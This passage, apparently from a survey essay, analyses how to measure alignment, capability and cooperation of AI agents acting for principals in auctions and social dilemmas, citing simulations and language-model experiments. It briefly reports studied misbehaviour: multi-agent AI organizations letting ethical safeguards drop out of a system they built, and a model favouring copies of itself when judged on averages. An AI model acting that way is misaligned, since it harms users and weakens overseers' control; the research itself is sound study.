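In a second-price auction, a person bidding directly has no reason to lie about their value, but a person who delegates to a learning agent can have one. Suppose two agents have learned to bid for users with values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent always wins. The second earns nothing whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid its full 0.5 and often bids much less. The winner pays those low bids, about 0.27 on average in the simulations. Against the same rival with a value of 0.5, a user with a true value of 0.4 would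 lose every auction by reporting honestly. By reporting a value of 1, that user always wins and makes an average profit of about 0.13, even though the rival values the item more.

Kolumbus and Nisan study users who delegate their bidding in a first-price auction to learning algorithms. They prove that for a large class of these algorithms, if the bidding settles into a stable pattern, the user who reports the higher value to their algorithm wins and pays about as much as the other user's reported value. The users therefore face the same incentives as people bidding directly in a second-price auction, and do best to report their true values.

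They also simulated a first-price auction for two spaces on a page, where the lower space gets half as many clicks. When both users are honest, the seller receives 31 per cent of the total value. When both choose their reports strategically, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates somewhat, and the seller's share drops to 11 per cent. The users gain as they would from collusion, although neither they nor their agents agreed to anything. If we consider only the users' profits, the misaligned agents appear to have a higher CC.

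False reports can also hurt everyone who makes them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms are honest, each earns 1/36. Understating the cost by 0.1 has the same effect as paying a manager a bonus of 0.1 per unit sold, and tempts both firms for the same reason. Both report a cost of 2/5, and each earns only 1/50. In another of their games, false reports leave both users better off because they stop one user's agent from always playing one particular strategy.

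### When honesty pays

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general condition for when a principal can gain by misreporting. An agent is treated as a fixed rule that turns each possible report into an action, while the other principals report honestly. The *reachable* actions are those that some report would produce. Dube then compares the principal's payoff from an honest report with two benchmarks:

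- *Overall regret* is the shortfall from the best action of all.
- *Within-range regret* is the shortfall from the best reachable action.

The most a principal can gain by misreporting equals the within-range regret. This holds because choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable action, so the best report leads to the best reachable action.

In a first-price auction, a principal whose agent bids whatever value it is given can gain by underreporting. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*, so a principal with value *v* expects a profit of (*v* − *b*)*b*. An honest report leads to a bid of *v* and no profit. The best report is *v*/2, which gives an expected profit of *v*²/4. A principal with a value of 0.8 therefore does best by reporting 0.4, for an expected profit of 0.16. With the same agent in a second-price auction,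 an honest report is best. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for learning agents, so whether honest reporting is best depends on the agent as well as the auction.

The two regrets are equal in this example because every bid is reachable. They can differ if the agent bids only a quarter of the reported value and reports can't exceed 1, so that no report leads to a bid above 0.25:

| True value | Profit if honest | Best reachable profit | Best possible profit | Within-range regret | Overall regret |
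|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.1375 | 0.16 | 0.0175 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

(The table gives overall regret for each value separately, while Dube's formal definition takes the largest over all values.) The agent falls furthest short for the principal with a value of 1, yet that principal has no reason to lie. An agent that always bids zero is useless, but it also gives nobody a reason to lie. The lack of a reason to lie is therefore weak evidence that an agent serves its principal well.

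Dube generated 60,000 random games to see how often the two regrets differ. Within-range regret was smaller than overall regret in 58 per cent of them and zero in 20 per cent. Its mean was 1.17, compared with 1.64 for overall regret. So a better report could often recover much of the loss, but not all of it. These frequencies may differ in real markets, which random games need not resemble.

Dube also tested 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Dube told the models to maximise the client's expected profit and varied the client's stated value from 50 to 650. Apart from rounding, seventeen models always made the best possible bid, which is half the stated value up to a ceiling of 300, so their clients would have gained nothing by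 lying about their value. Some smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, bid less precisely. When Dube switched to a second-price auction for five of the models, all five bid the full stated value up to 300, which is an optimal bid in that auction. These results are good evidence of control in a textbook auction, but the test did not measure cooperation because each model faced only one fixed rival.

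### Is a false report a control failure?

Both regrets use the principal's true payoffs, so they combine IA with individual capability (IC). Dube treats positive within-range regret as a sign of misalignment, but it can also reflect low capability. The agent that bids a quarter of the reported value would have the same regrets whether it had the wrong goal or had the right goal and miscalculated. Overall regret measures capability alone only if the agent's goal is known to match its principal's. In that case, dividing overall regret by the gap between the best and worst available payoffs gives 1 − IC. Dube's distinction is still useful because it separates losses that a principal can repair with a better report from losses that it can repair only by changing agents.

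Strategic reports also fit poorly with the assumption by Sourbut and colleagues that only agents act, because users act when they choose what to report. One way to include these reports is to build the agents' payoff table from the reported values. The user who reports 1 instead of 0.4 then has a misaligned agent and profits from it. The item goes to this user, who values it at 0.4, instead of to the user who values it at 0.5, and the resulting loss in total value looks like the effect of a control failure.

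Feng and colleagues instead treat the reports as the advertisers' strategies, and the bidding programs and auctions together as the rules of the game. On this view the advertisers are the players, no separate agent can be misaligned, and the same loss is a failure of cooperation between advertisers. Neither description is wrong, and which one is more useful depends on whether someone can change the agents or only the rules under which advertisers instruct them.

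The choice also affects what an observer can measure, because calculating IA requires the principals' true preferences and a platform sees only their instructions. An advertiser who states a budget of $2.47 may have no more money to spend, or may have plenty and want a lower price.

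## Simulated games and language-model agents: estimating the measures from data

Most observers of AI agents, such as an advertising platform, lack the data needed to calculate individual alignment (IA). The earlier values for the cars and the managers came from complete payoff tables, which nobody has for agents in everyday use. Sourbut and colleagues used simulations to study how the principals' welfare varies with the four measures in random games and how well an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes.

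### Random games with chosen measures

A utility function lists one number per outcome, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per outcome. Sourbut and colleagues draw each principal's list from a normal distribution, normalise it, and give it a random size between 0.5 and 1.5 and a random constant between −1 and 1. They then rotate the arrows until the principals' collective alignment (CA) has the chosen value. They generate each agent's utilities the same way, with a rotation that sets the agent's individual alignment (IA).

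The IA calculation uses the mean as the centre and Euclidean length as the size, so an IA of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 between the agent's and the principal's payoffs, and an IA of 0.5 to a correlation of 0.5.

For each game, the program finds the equilibria and lists every outcome that agents with the chosen capabilities might reach, without having agents play the game. The reachable outcomes are those where the agents' welfare is at least what their collective capability (CC) guarantees and at most *w*(ε) + *w*max − *w*(0). The program then takes the unweighted average of the principals' welfare over these outcomes. It considers only pure strategies, because no known method finds all the mixed ε-Nash equilibria of large games.

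In the main experiment, one of the four measures rose from 0 to 1 while the others stayed at 0.9. Each step used 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as each measure rose. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, because agents can coordinate easily when there are few outcomes. Low CA also limited what the principals could get, even when everything else was nearly perfect.

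The equal weighting may explain part of this ranking. Suppose the two self-driving cars make no individual mistakes. With a CC of 0, the outcomes AA, AB and BA are all on the list, and the passengers' average over them is 3.5. With any higher CC, only AB and BA remain, and the average is 4. Under equal weighting, cooperation therefore raises the passengers' average by 0.5. But cars that do not cooperate would end up at AA, where the average is 2.5, so cooperation would actually raise it by 1.5.

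In further runs, the games had about 10, 100 or 1,000 outcomes, the fixed measures ranged from 0 to 1, and each step used ten games. Welfare depended on each measure in much the same way, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. Both effects would be expected from the misalignment term in Theorem 1.

Sourbut and colleagues also plotted 100,000 simulated games with four principal-agent pairs. In each plot, they fixed the calibration ratios (each principal's size divided by its agent's) and let CA vary. When one pair's ratio differed from the others, the principals could lose welfare even if the agents were fully aligned and had no regret of their own, as in the game with options X and Y.

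The bounds are theorems, so they hold in all of these games. The simulations add information about typical welfare, which the bounds do not describe. But random payoffs lack the structure of a road network or an auction, so the relative importance of the measures may differ in those settings.

### Estimating the measures from a sample of outcomes

Suppose an observer has a sample of outcomes, along with every agent's and principal's payoff at each one. The observer can estimate alignment by applying the usual formulas to these outcomes. This works well if the sample is random, but agents don't choose outcomes at random. If car 1 always takes the autobahn, the sample contains only AA and AB, and leaves out BA, the outcome car 1 and its passenger disagree about most. They both prefer AB to AA, so the estimated IA is 1, while the true value is 1/3.

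Capability is harder to estimate, because it compares what agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Agents with fixed capabilities may never reach the better or worse outcomes needed for the comparison. Watching them only together also doesn't reveal how well each would do alone, or the reverse. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees the agents both alone and together, that the data eventually cover every outcome the agents' capabilities allow, and that no utility is negative. Their Proposition 8 then gives two upper limits:

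CC ≤ lowest joint welfare observed / highest joint welfare observed

IC ≤ lowest observed value of (utility reached / best utility observed against the same behaviour by others)

The first limit follows from the definition of CC. Agents acting together produce a welfare between *w*(ε) + CC × *G* and *w*(ε) + *G*, where *G* is the gap *w*max − *w*(0). The ratio of the lower figure to the higher one is exactly CC if *w*(ε) is zero. A positive *w*(ε) pushes the ratio towards 1 because it adds the same amount to both figures.

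For the two cars, this makes the limit very loose. With a CC of 0.5, their average welfare lies between 3.5 and 4 (or between 7 and 8 if we add their payoffs), so the upper limit is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Even if their CC were 0, the limit would be 3/4. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the limit from 0.875 to 0.96, even though nothing about the cars has changed. An observer who knew that the cars average 3 without cooperation could subtract 3 from both figures and get (3.5 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 0.5, the true value.

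This example treats each observation as an average over many trips. If the observer instead records single trips, only the outcomes AB and BA meet the guarantee of 3.5. Both give the cars 4, so the limit is 1 and rules out nothing.

The limit for individual capability (IC) can be much tighter. Suppose car 1 takes the autobahn nine times out of ten. Against a car on the beachfront road, it averages 5.4 out of a possible 6, so the limit is 0.9, which equals its true IC. An observer who saw it only against a car on the autobahn would calculate a limit of 2.9/3, or about 0.97.

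Small samples make both limits looser, because they may miss the agents' worst results and their best alternatives. The errors therefore all make agents look more capable than they are. In a test on 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. They leave open whether stronger assumptions would give better estimates of capability.

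### Language models with and without a way to cooperate

Researchers can put the same language models into the same game with and without a means of cooperating, which an observer of deployed agents can't do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma with claims from $2 to $5, a trust game and a public goods game with three players. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

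They then added one of several mechanisms to each game:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see the new partner's record, in one version together with the records of that partner's past partners.
- *Mediation*: players may hand their decision to a mediator, whose choices depend on who else has done so.
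- *Contracts*: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
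|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In all four games, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and mutual cooperation gives the highest average payoff, so these figures measure the share of the gap between *w*(0) and *w*max that the models recovered. Mutual defection also gives the lowest possible average payoff, so individual mistakes can't push welfare below *w*(0). If the points represent the models' preferences, each figure is an upper limit on CC, because CC counts only the share that agents are *sure* to recover.

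The models and the basic games are the same in every row, so CC depends on the available institutions as well as on the agents. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, with a slightly weaker result for the version of reputation that shows only the partner's record. But defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, and the mechanisms differed greatly in practice. The averages don't show how the players share the gains. In the trust game, an average of 10 may mean that both players get 10, or that one gets 20 and the other nothing.

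The data identify CC only if we assume that each model's utility is its own points, because an aligned agent that plays badly can make the same choices as a less aligned agent that plays perfectly. Without a mechanism, nearly all of the models always defected, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If GPT-4o's utility is only its own points, defecting is always its best response, so its IC is about 0.5 and its IA with a principal who wants those points is 1. If its utility also includes half of the other player's points, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so its IC is 1 and its IA is 2/3 with the midpoint and the maximum norm.

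The models' written reasoning offers some help. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", which suggests a mistake. Throughout the analysis, Tewolde and colleagues make the usual assumption that an agent's utility includes everything it cares about, and they point out that the games would not be real dilemmas otherwise.

### Known partners and contributions that help nobody

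In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a different design, which can rule out some explanations. They ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, then with probability *p* all the players lose whatever they have kept. The group does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below 1/2, and exactly 120 units in total, for example 20 from each player, when *p* is above 1/2.

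When *p* is 0, contributing costs the player money and benefits nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the other players' payoffs can explain a contribution. Four of the five models still contributed (first column of the table). The standard prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's own goal. The second column shows contributions under a more neutrally worded prompt, which said that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

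| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, goal stated | IC beside partners who always pay 4 | IC beside partners who always pay 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Neutral wording without the goal made little difference, so stating the goal caused most of the change. Claude and Gemini could evidently tell that paying was pointless, so their earlier contributions probably came from pursuing something other than their own payoff, such as the target in the prompt. Grok kept paying nearly everything, which could mean either that it did not adopt the stated goal or that it pursued it badly.

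The last two columns come from games in which one model played under the standard prompt with five scripted partners. If the partners always pay 4, the group reaches the target without the model. If they always pay 0, the group can't reach it at all. In both cases the best reply is to pay nothing and the worst is to pay all 40, so IC, measured in the player's own payoff, is 1 minus the share of the 40 units that the model paid. Scripted partners therefore let an observer calculate IC exactly, provided that the payoff is the model's objective.

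The models weren't told that their partners were following a script, so some early payments may have been reasonable attempts to find out how the others would behave. That reason can't explain payments made after the outcome was settled. With partners who always paid 4, Grok paid another 16.2 units on average after the pool had reached its target, while Gemini paid nothing more. Huynh and colleagues note that arithmetic errors may explain some of these late payments, because the prompt did not show the running total.

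The same fixed habit can look skilful in one game and incompetent in another. In groups made up entirely of copies of Gemini, almost every copy paid exactly 20 at every level of risk. When *p* is 0.9, this is optimal. Each copy keeps 20, compared with an expected 4 in the equilibrium where nobody pays, so the group recovers the whole gap. When *p* is 0.1, a copy that stopped paying would expect 36 instead of 20, so its IC is 20/36, or about 0.56. Nobody pays in the only equilibrium, which is also the best outcome for the group, so there is no gap for CC to measure. The loss of 16 per player comes entirely from individual mistakes.

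Again, whether these are mistakes depends on the agent's preferences. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified correctly which plan paid more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. A very cautious player might give the same answers and still pay 20 to avoid a small risk of losing everything.

CC also depends on who else is in the group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. An observer could not have predicted this result from testing each model only with copies of itself.

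### The agent's utility is the missing quantity

All four measures require the agents' utilities. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent's utilities may be unknown, and use the term only for the preferences that the agent's behaviour expresses. They avoid the problem in their own test by including the agents' payoffs in the data. Experimenters usually use points instead of utilities.

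*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate the utilities instead. Three language models played three social dilemmas against scripted partners, in 500 scenarios per dilemma. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the researchers did not have to guess what the model expected the partner to do. The paper assumes that a model's utility may depend on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also allows for several kinds of imperfect play, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous move or choosing at random.

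The preferences and the imperfections are estimated together because the same choice can come from either. A low contribution may mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff, or that it ignores benefits in later rounds. Varying the scenarios helps to separate these explanations, since a selfish model and a short-sighted one will behave differently in some of them.

This method can come close to measuring IA. The researchers instructed the models to follow 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about their own payoff, and compared these instructions with the preferences inferred from the models' play. The two broadly agreed, though the match varied somewhat by model, game and kind of priority. Preferences inferred from one game also helped predict play in the others, and did so more reliably than preferences inferred from standard choice tests outside the games.

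Even this method leaves the *size* of an agent's utilities unknown, and CA and calibration depend on it. In the model used by Abels and colleagues, the probability of an action, leaving aside repetition and random lapses, is proportional to exp(β*q*), where *q* is the value of the action to the agent and β measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. Multiplying all the values by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so we cannot distinguish a strong preference pursued inconsistently from a weak one pursued consistently. The researchers fix the scale in advance, which is enough for IA but leaves calibration unknown.

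Some inconsistency in play helps the observer learn players' utilities. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) considers a moderator who learns these utilities from players' responses to recommendations. Learning becomes impossible as the players approach perfect rationality, because a player who always picks the best option reveals which option it prefers, but not by how much.

The motive behind a generous choice also matters. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, let models choose between packages of tasks that earned credits for themselves and for another model. When told that future partners would see its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits, which suggests that it was partly seeking a good reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, valuing most other models' credits as highly as its own whether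 or not its choices were public.

If a principal cares only about its own agent's credits, an agent that gives in order to earn more later can be perfectly aligned, but one that gives out of concern for the other model has an IA below 1. The same gift may therefore be evidence of high capability or of low alignment.

Even a good estimate may apply only to one prompt. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that they would be judged on average credits over many repeated runs, Sol became much less generous and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation also changes when all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by the same number, although this leaves a rational player's preferences unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using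 such choice experiments to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function. A principal who rewords a model's instructions may therefore need to estimate IA again.

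## Whether the split is well defined

Even if an observer knew every agent's utilities, calculating the four measures would require choosing which play to score, which units to use and which outcomes to include. The resulting numbers still might not show how much of a loss each failure had caused.

### Two kinds of play behind the capability scores

No single way of driving fits the scores in the worked example with the two self-driving cars, where the cars' individual capabilities (IC) are 0.9 and 0.7 and their collective capability (CC) is 0.5. The ICs imply that car 1 takes the autobahn at least 90 per cent of the time and car 2 at least 70 per cent. Their average welfare is then at most 3.3 (6.6 if we add their payoffs), which they reach when car 1 always takes the autobahn and car 2 does so 70 per cent of the time. A CC of 0.5 requires an average of 3.5. Even if the cars coordinated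 so that they never both left the autobahn on the same trip, they would average only 3.4.

The conflict is worse in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent with an IC of 1 always defects and a pair with a CC of 1 always cooperates. If both scores describe the same play, no pair can score 1 on both. The proposition that fully capable agents reach their maximal welfare would then hold in this game only because no agents meet its conditions.

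The contradiction disappears if IC describes agents acting alone and CC describes agents acting together, as Sourbut and colleagues assume when they estimate the scores from data. But if the agents always cooperate, they never act alone, so IC then describes behaviour that never occurs.

It is also unclear what happens to individual mistakes once the agents cooperate. A CC of 1 would mean that the two cars always take different roads. Car 2, which takes the wrong road 30 per cent of the time when acting alone, would have to carry out the joint plan without error. This is plausible if its mistakes come from misjudging what car 1 will do, but not if its navigation is unreliable.

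The two scores aren't calculated fully separately either. CC counts upwards from *w*(ε), the lowest welfare that the agents' individual mistakes allow. For cars that make no mistakes this is 3, so an average of 3.5 gives a CC of 0.5. For cars with an IC of 0.5 each, *w*(ε) is 2.75, and the same average gives a CC of 0.75. The pair that makes mistakes therefore gets a higher CC for the same result. This is arguably what Sourbut and colleagues intend, because they want cooperation to be able to make up for individual mistakes.

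### When collective capability has no single value

A given CC means only that the agents achieve *at least* a certain welfare. Cars that always take different roads average 4, which meets the minimums of 3, 3.5 and 4 for CCs of 0, 0.5 and 1, so all three are valid. The obvious fix is to take the largest CC that satisfies the definition, which here is 1.

The upper limit that Sourbut and colleagues use in their simulations, *w*(ε) + *w*max − *w*(0), is reasonable when individual mistakes do little harm, but it can exclude the most natural outcome. In the game with options A, B and C, *w*max and *w*(0) are both 1,000. If both agents have an IC of 0.9, *w*(ε) is 9, so the lower and upper limits are both 9. Only the outcome where both agents play B would fall within these limits, although they might well both play A.

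Taking the largest value doesn't help when the worst equilibrium is already optimal. The gap *w*max − *w*(0) is then zero, and every CC from 0 to 1 gives the same guarantee, so assigning the players a particular CC is meaningless. This happens in the corrected car game, where car 1 has its passenger's payoffs and the only equilibrium is the best outcome. It also happens in every game of pure conflict, where collective alignment (CA) is 0. If the mean is the centre and Euclidean length is the size, CA is 0 only when the players' average utility is the same at every outcome, which leaves no welfare for cooperation to recover.

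An undefined CC does no harm in Theorem 1, the bound on the principals' regret, because the theorem multiplies 1 − CC by the gap. It matters when comparing scores across games. Agents that reach 99.9 when they could have reached 100 have a CC of 0 if 99.9 is their worst equilibrium. Agents that reach 90 out of 100 have a CC of 0.9 if their worst equilibrium gives 0. The first group has the lower score even though it lost a hundredth as much. For most purposes, the loss itself would be better to report.

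### Whose units the agents' welfare uses

CC also depends on how the players' utilities are scaled. Suppose Ada's and Bo's loyal assistants agree on a morning call, but one of them forgets half the time. The expected utilities are then 12 for Ada and 3 for Bo, an average of 7.5. The worst equilibrium gives an average of 5 and the best outcome 15, so the assistants recover a quarter of the gap. If we multiply Bo's utilities by 4, the same behaviour gives an average of 12, while the worst equilibrium gives 11 and the best outcome 28. The assistants then recover only a seventeenth of the gap, although nobody's preferences or behaviour has changed.

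Sourbut and colleagues reply that an observer need not know the right units in advance. They treat successful cooperation as *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. When no such gains remain, the outcome is Pareto-optimal. If the agents can randomise jointly, that outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so the observer can work out weights that fit the outcome they reach. On this view, the agents' "welfare" only describes the direction in which they move when they cooperate, and nobody has to claim that the agents' utilities are comparable.

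Part of the theory requires no weights. Loyal agents have the same Pareto-optimal outcomes as their principals, so loyal, fully cooperative agents are guaranteed to reach one of those outcomes, whatever units are used to measure welfare.

The reply works for agents that cooperate fully, though it may not determine the weights exactly. If the assistants always book the morning, we can infer only that they weight Bo's utilities at most 8/3 times as much as Ada's. If they always book the afternoon, the ratio is at least 8/3. Either pair of assistants has a CC of 1 under its own weights, so any objection to who gained is an objection to calibration, the match between the agents' weights and the principals'.

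Partial cooperation is harder to reconcile with the reply, because the weighted sum can rise without both principals gaining. Bo expects 3 from the forgetful assistants, but would expect 4 at the worst equilibrium. So the pair has a CC of 0.25 on the original scale even though Bo is worse off than without any cooperation. Full cooperation can also leave one player worse off. In one of the games studied by Geffner and colleagues, two players get 0 each at equilibrium, and the outcome with the highest total gives them 10 and −3. An agent that accepts only mutual gains would refuse this outcome unless the other player compensated it. Some behaviour that raises CC therefore isn't cooperation in the sense the reply relies on.

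### Outcomes that nobody chooses

Alignment scores can change even when the play stays the same. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.95 and mutual defection gives each 0.05 has a third action called ruin. Both agents get −*L*/2 if one chooses ruin and −*L* if both do. Defecting is better than ruin whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium and loyal agents still lose 0.9 each.

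| Payoff if both choose ruin | CA, midpoint and maximum norm | CA, mean and Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin not available | 0 | 0.26 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| −9 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| −99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the midpoint and the maximum norm, CA is *L*/(1 + *L*). The two agents' payoffs still differ by at most 1 at any outcome, but each agent's payoffs now span 1 + *L*, and CA measures disagreement relative to that span.

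Individual alignment (IA) rises in the same way. An agent whose preferences over the original four outcomes are the reverse of its principal's has an IA of 0 in the original game. If the agent and its principal share the payoffs from ruin, and *L* is 9, its IA is 0.9, though they still disagree about every outcome that anyone has a reason to bring about.

The welfare bounds don't have this problem, because they multiply misalignment by the size of the utilities. Proposition 7 bounds the gap between ideal and maximal welfare this way. In the example, the possibility of ruin raises the size by the same factor as it lowers 1 − CA, so the bound is 0.5 for every *L*. The score is misleading only if someone quotes it without the size.

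Sourbut and colleagues deliberately count every outcome, and the agents in the example do agree that ruin would be terrible. That agreement would matter to anyone deciding whether to leave the agents in charge of dangerous equipment, but it is no evidence that they will cooperate. Restricting the score to equilibria would not solve the problem because, as Sourbut and colleagues point out, one would still have to decide how much weight to give each equilibrium.

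Their five requirements don't determine a unique formula either. Different norms can satisfy them, and Sourbut and colleagues say that some formulas without norms would too. Whether a given pair's alignment is 0.5 or 0.64 is therefore partly a matter of convention, but a score of 1 means identical preferences under all the norms considered here.

### Rival measures of alignment

CA is only one possible answer to the AI Alignment Forum question about two-by-two games, which Alex Turner posted in 2021. Vanessa Kosoy proposed to look at what the players do. Fix both players' strategies, and compare what player A gets with the worst and best that player B could have given A:

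alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − lowest B could give A) / (highest B could give A − lowest B could give A)

This is the formula for IC with A's payoffs in place of B's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects scores 0 and one that cooperates scores 1. The score need not be symmetric. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the first is fully aligned with the second, but the second is not fully aligned with the first. Turner thought the ratio answered the question, and saw it as an advantage that it does not depend on B's own payoffs.

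Another participant objected that the ratio scores outcomes, which can be good or bad for A, but only agents and their incentives can be aligned with A. In the self-driving car example, when both cars take the autobahn, passenger 1 gets 2 but would have got 4 if car 1 had taken the beachfront road, so car 1 scores 0. When car 1 takes the beachfront road and car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 scores 1, although its preferences are the same. A car with exactly its passenger's preferences would also score 0 if it took the autobahn by mistake, so the ratio measures control as a whole and cannot separate its two parts.

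The ratio is also sometimes undefined. When both cars are on the autobahn, passenger 2 gets 3 whichever road car 2 takes, so the formula gives 0/0. Requiring the players to be at an equilibrium would bring incentives back in, but it can leave the ratio undefined at every equilibrium of a game. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose at random, so neither can affect the other's expected payoff, and the alignment of each with the other is 0/0.

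Several people suggested the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −1 in a game of pure conflict and 1 when the payoffs are always equal. Turner objected that correlation is the same in both directions, does not depend on how rational the players are, and gives every outcome equal weight. The second objection matters little if alignment and capability are supposed to be separate. The third is serious, because adding ruin with an *L* of 9 to the prisoner's dilemma above raises the correlation from about −0.10 to 0.99. CA has the same weakness because, with two players, equal sizes and Euclidean length, it is a rescaled correlation.

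*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* adapts a model of human contention from computational social science to large groups of people and AI agents. It scores misalignment by problem area, so it can show that a group agrees about one problem and is at odds over another, which a single number for a whole game can't show.

### Independent scores and separate causes

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent (Proposition 1), but this only establishes which combinations of values are possible. It doesn't determine how much of the welfare loss is due to each measure, just as being able to combine any width with any height doesn't determine how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

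The result implies little about causes, because its proof varies IA by changing only the *principals'* utilities, until they are as far from the agents' as required. A designer has to do the opposite, because the passengers' preferences are fixed and only the cars can change. Changing an agent's utilities also changes which outcomes are equilibria and how far the agents agree.

For example, giving car 1 its passenger's payoffs raises its IA from 1/3 to 1, but it also raises the cars' CA from 1/3 to 5/8, fixes the calibration and closes the gap that CC is supposed to measure. The passengers gain 2.5 each on average, but this gain comes from changing four quantities at once. In the example of altruistic drivers on congested roads, changing the drivers' goals could instead turn a traffic jam into an equilibrium.

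The effect of greater capability can even depend on alignment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same objectives fail to work together, from *conflict*, in which agents' objectives differ. According to the paper, miscoordination is expected to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. But the same progress may make things worse when the agents' objectives are in tension with the desired outcome.

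Cooperation can also affect control. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single AI agents with groups in which a manager agent divides the work among others. When asked to build a news recommendation system, single agents mostly combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards (30 of 50 runs), while the groups mostly used a language model alone (37 of 50). Dividing the work led the groups to try more approaches in another task, but it also let ethical constraints drop out. Poor coordination then prevented aligned agents from correcting misaligned ones. The result looks like a control failure to the person who set the task, but it comes partly from how the agents worked together.

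Better records won't always show which agent caused a failure. Reid and colleagues list three reasons why investigators may be unable to tell. The records may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to identify even in complete records. In the third case, which they call *diffuse causation*, the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, so there is no decisive step. Only the participating agents as a group can then be said to have caused the harm.

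### An exact division that leaves out control

Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound, but the loss can be divided exactly if we ask a simpler question. Jacob Stavrianos set out this division in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a project that Turner mentored. The project continued Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, and its purpose was to find a measure of alignment that might help explain when agents compete for power.

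The starting point is a pair of *Coordination-Alignment inequalities*:

actual welfare ≤ maximal welfare ≤ ideal welfare

Stavrianos uses sums of utilities, but averages work equally well. The first step is the Coordination inequality and the second is the Alignment inequality. Both follow directly from the definitions: no outcome can beat the best available one, and the best available outcome cannot give the players more than their separate favourites would. Subtracting gives an identity:

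ideal − actual = (ideal − maximal) + (maximal − actual)

The first part is what the players lose because they want different things, and the second is what they lose by missing the best available outcome.

| Case | Ideal | Maximal | Actual | Lost to conflict | Lost to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Bo, afternoon call | 18 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Passengers, both cars on the autobahn | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
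| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Traveller's dilemma, 100 claims | 101 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
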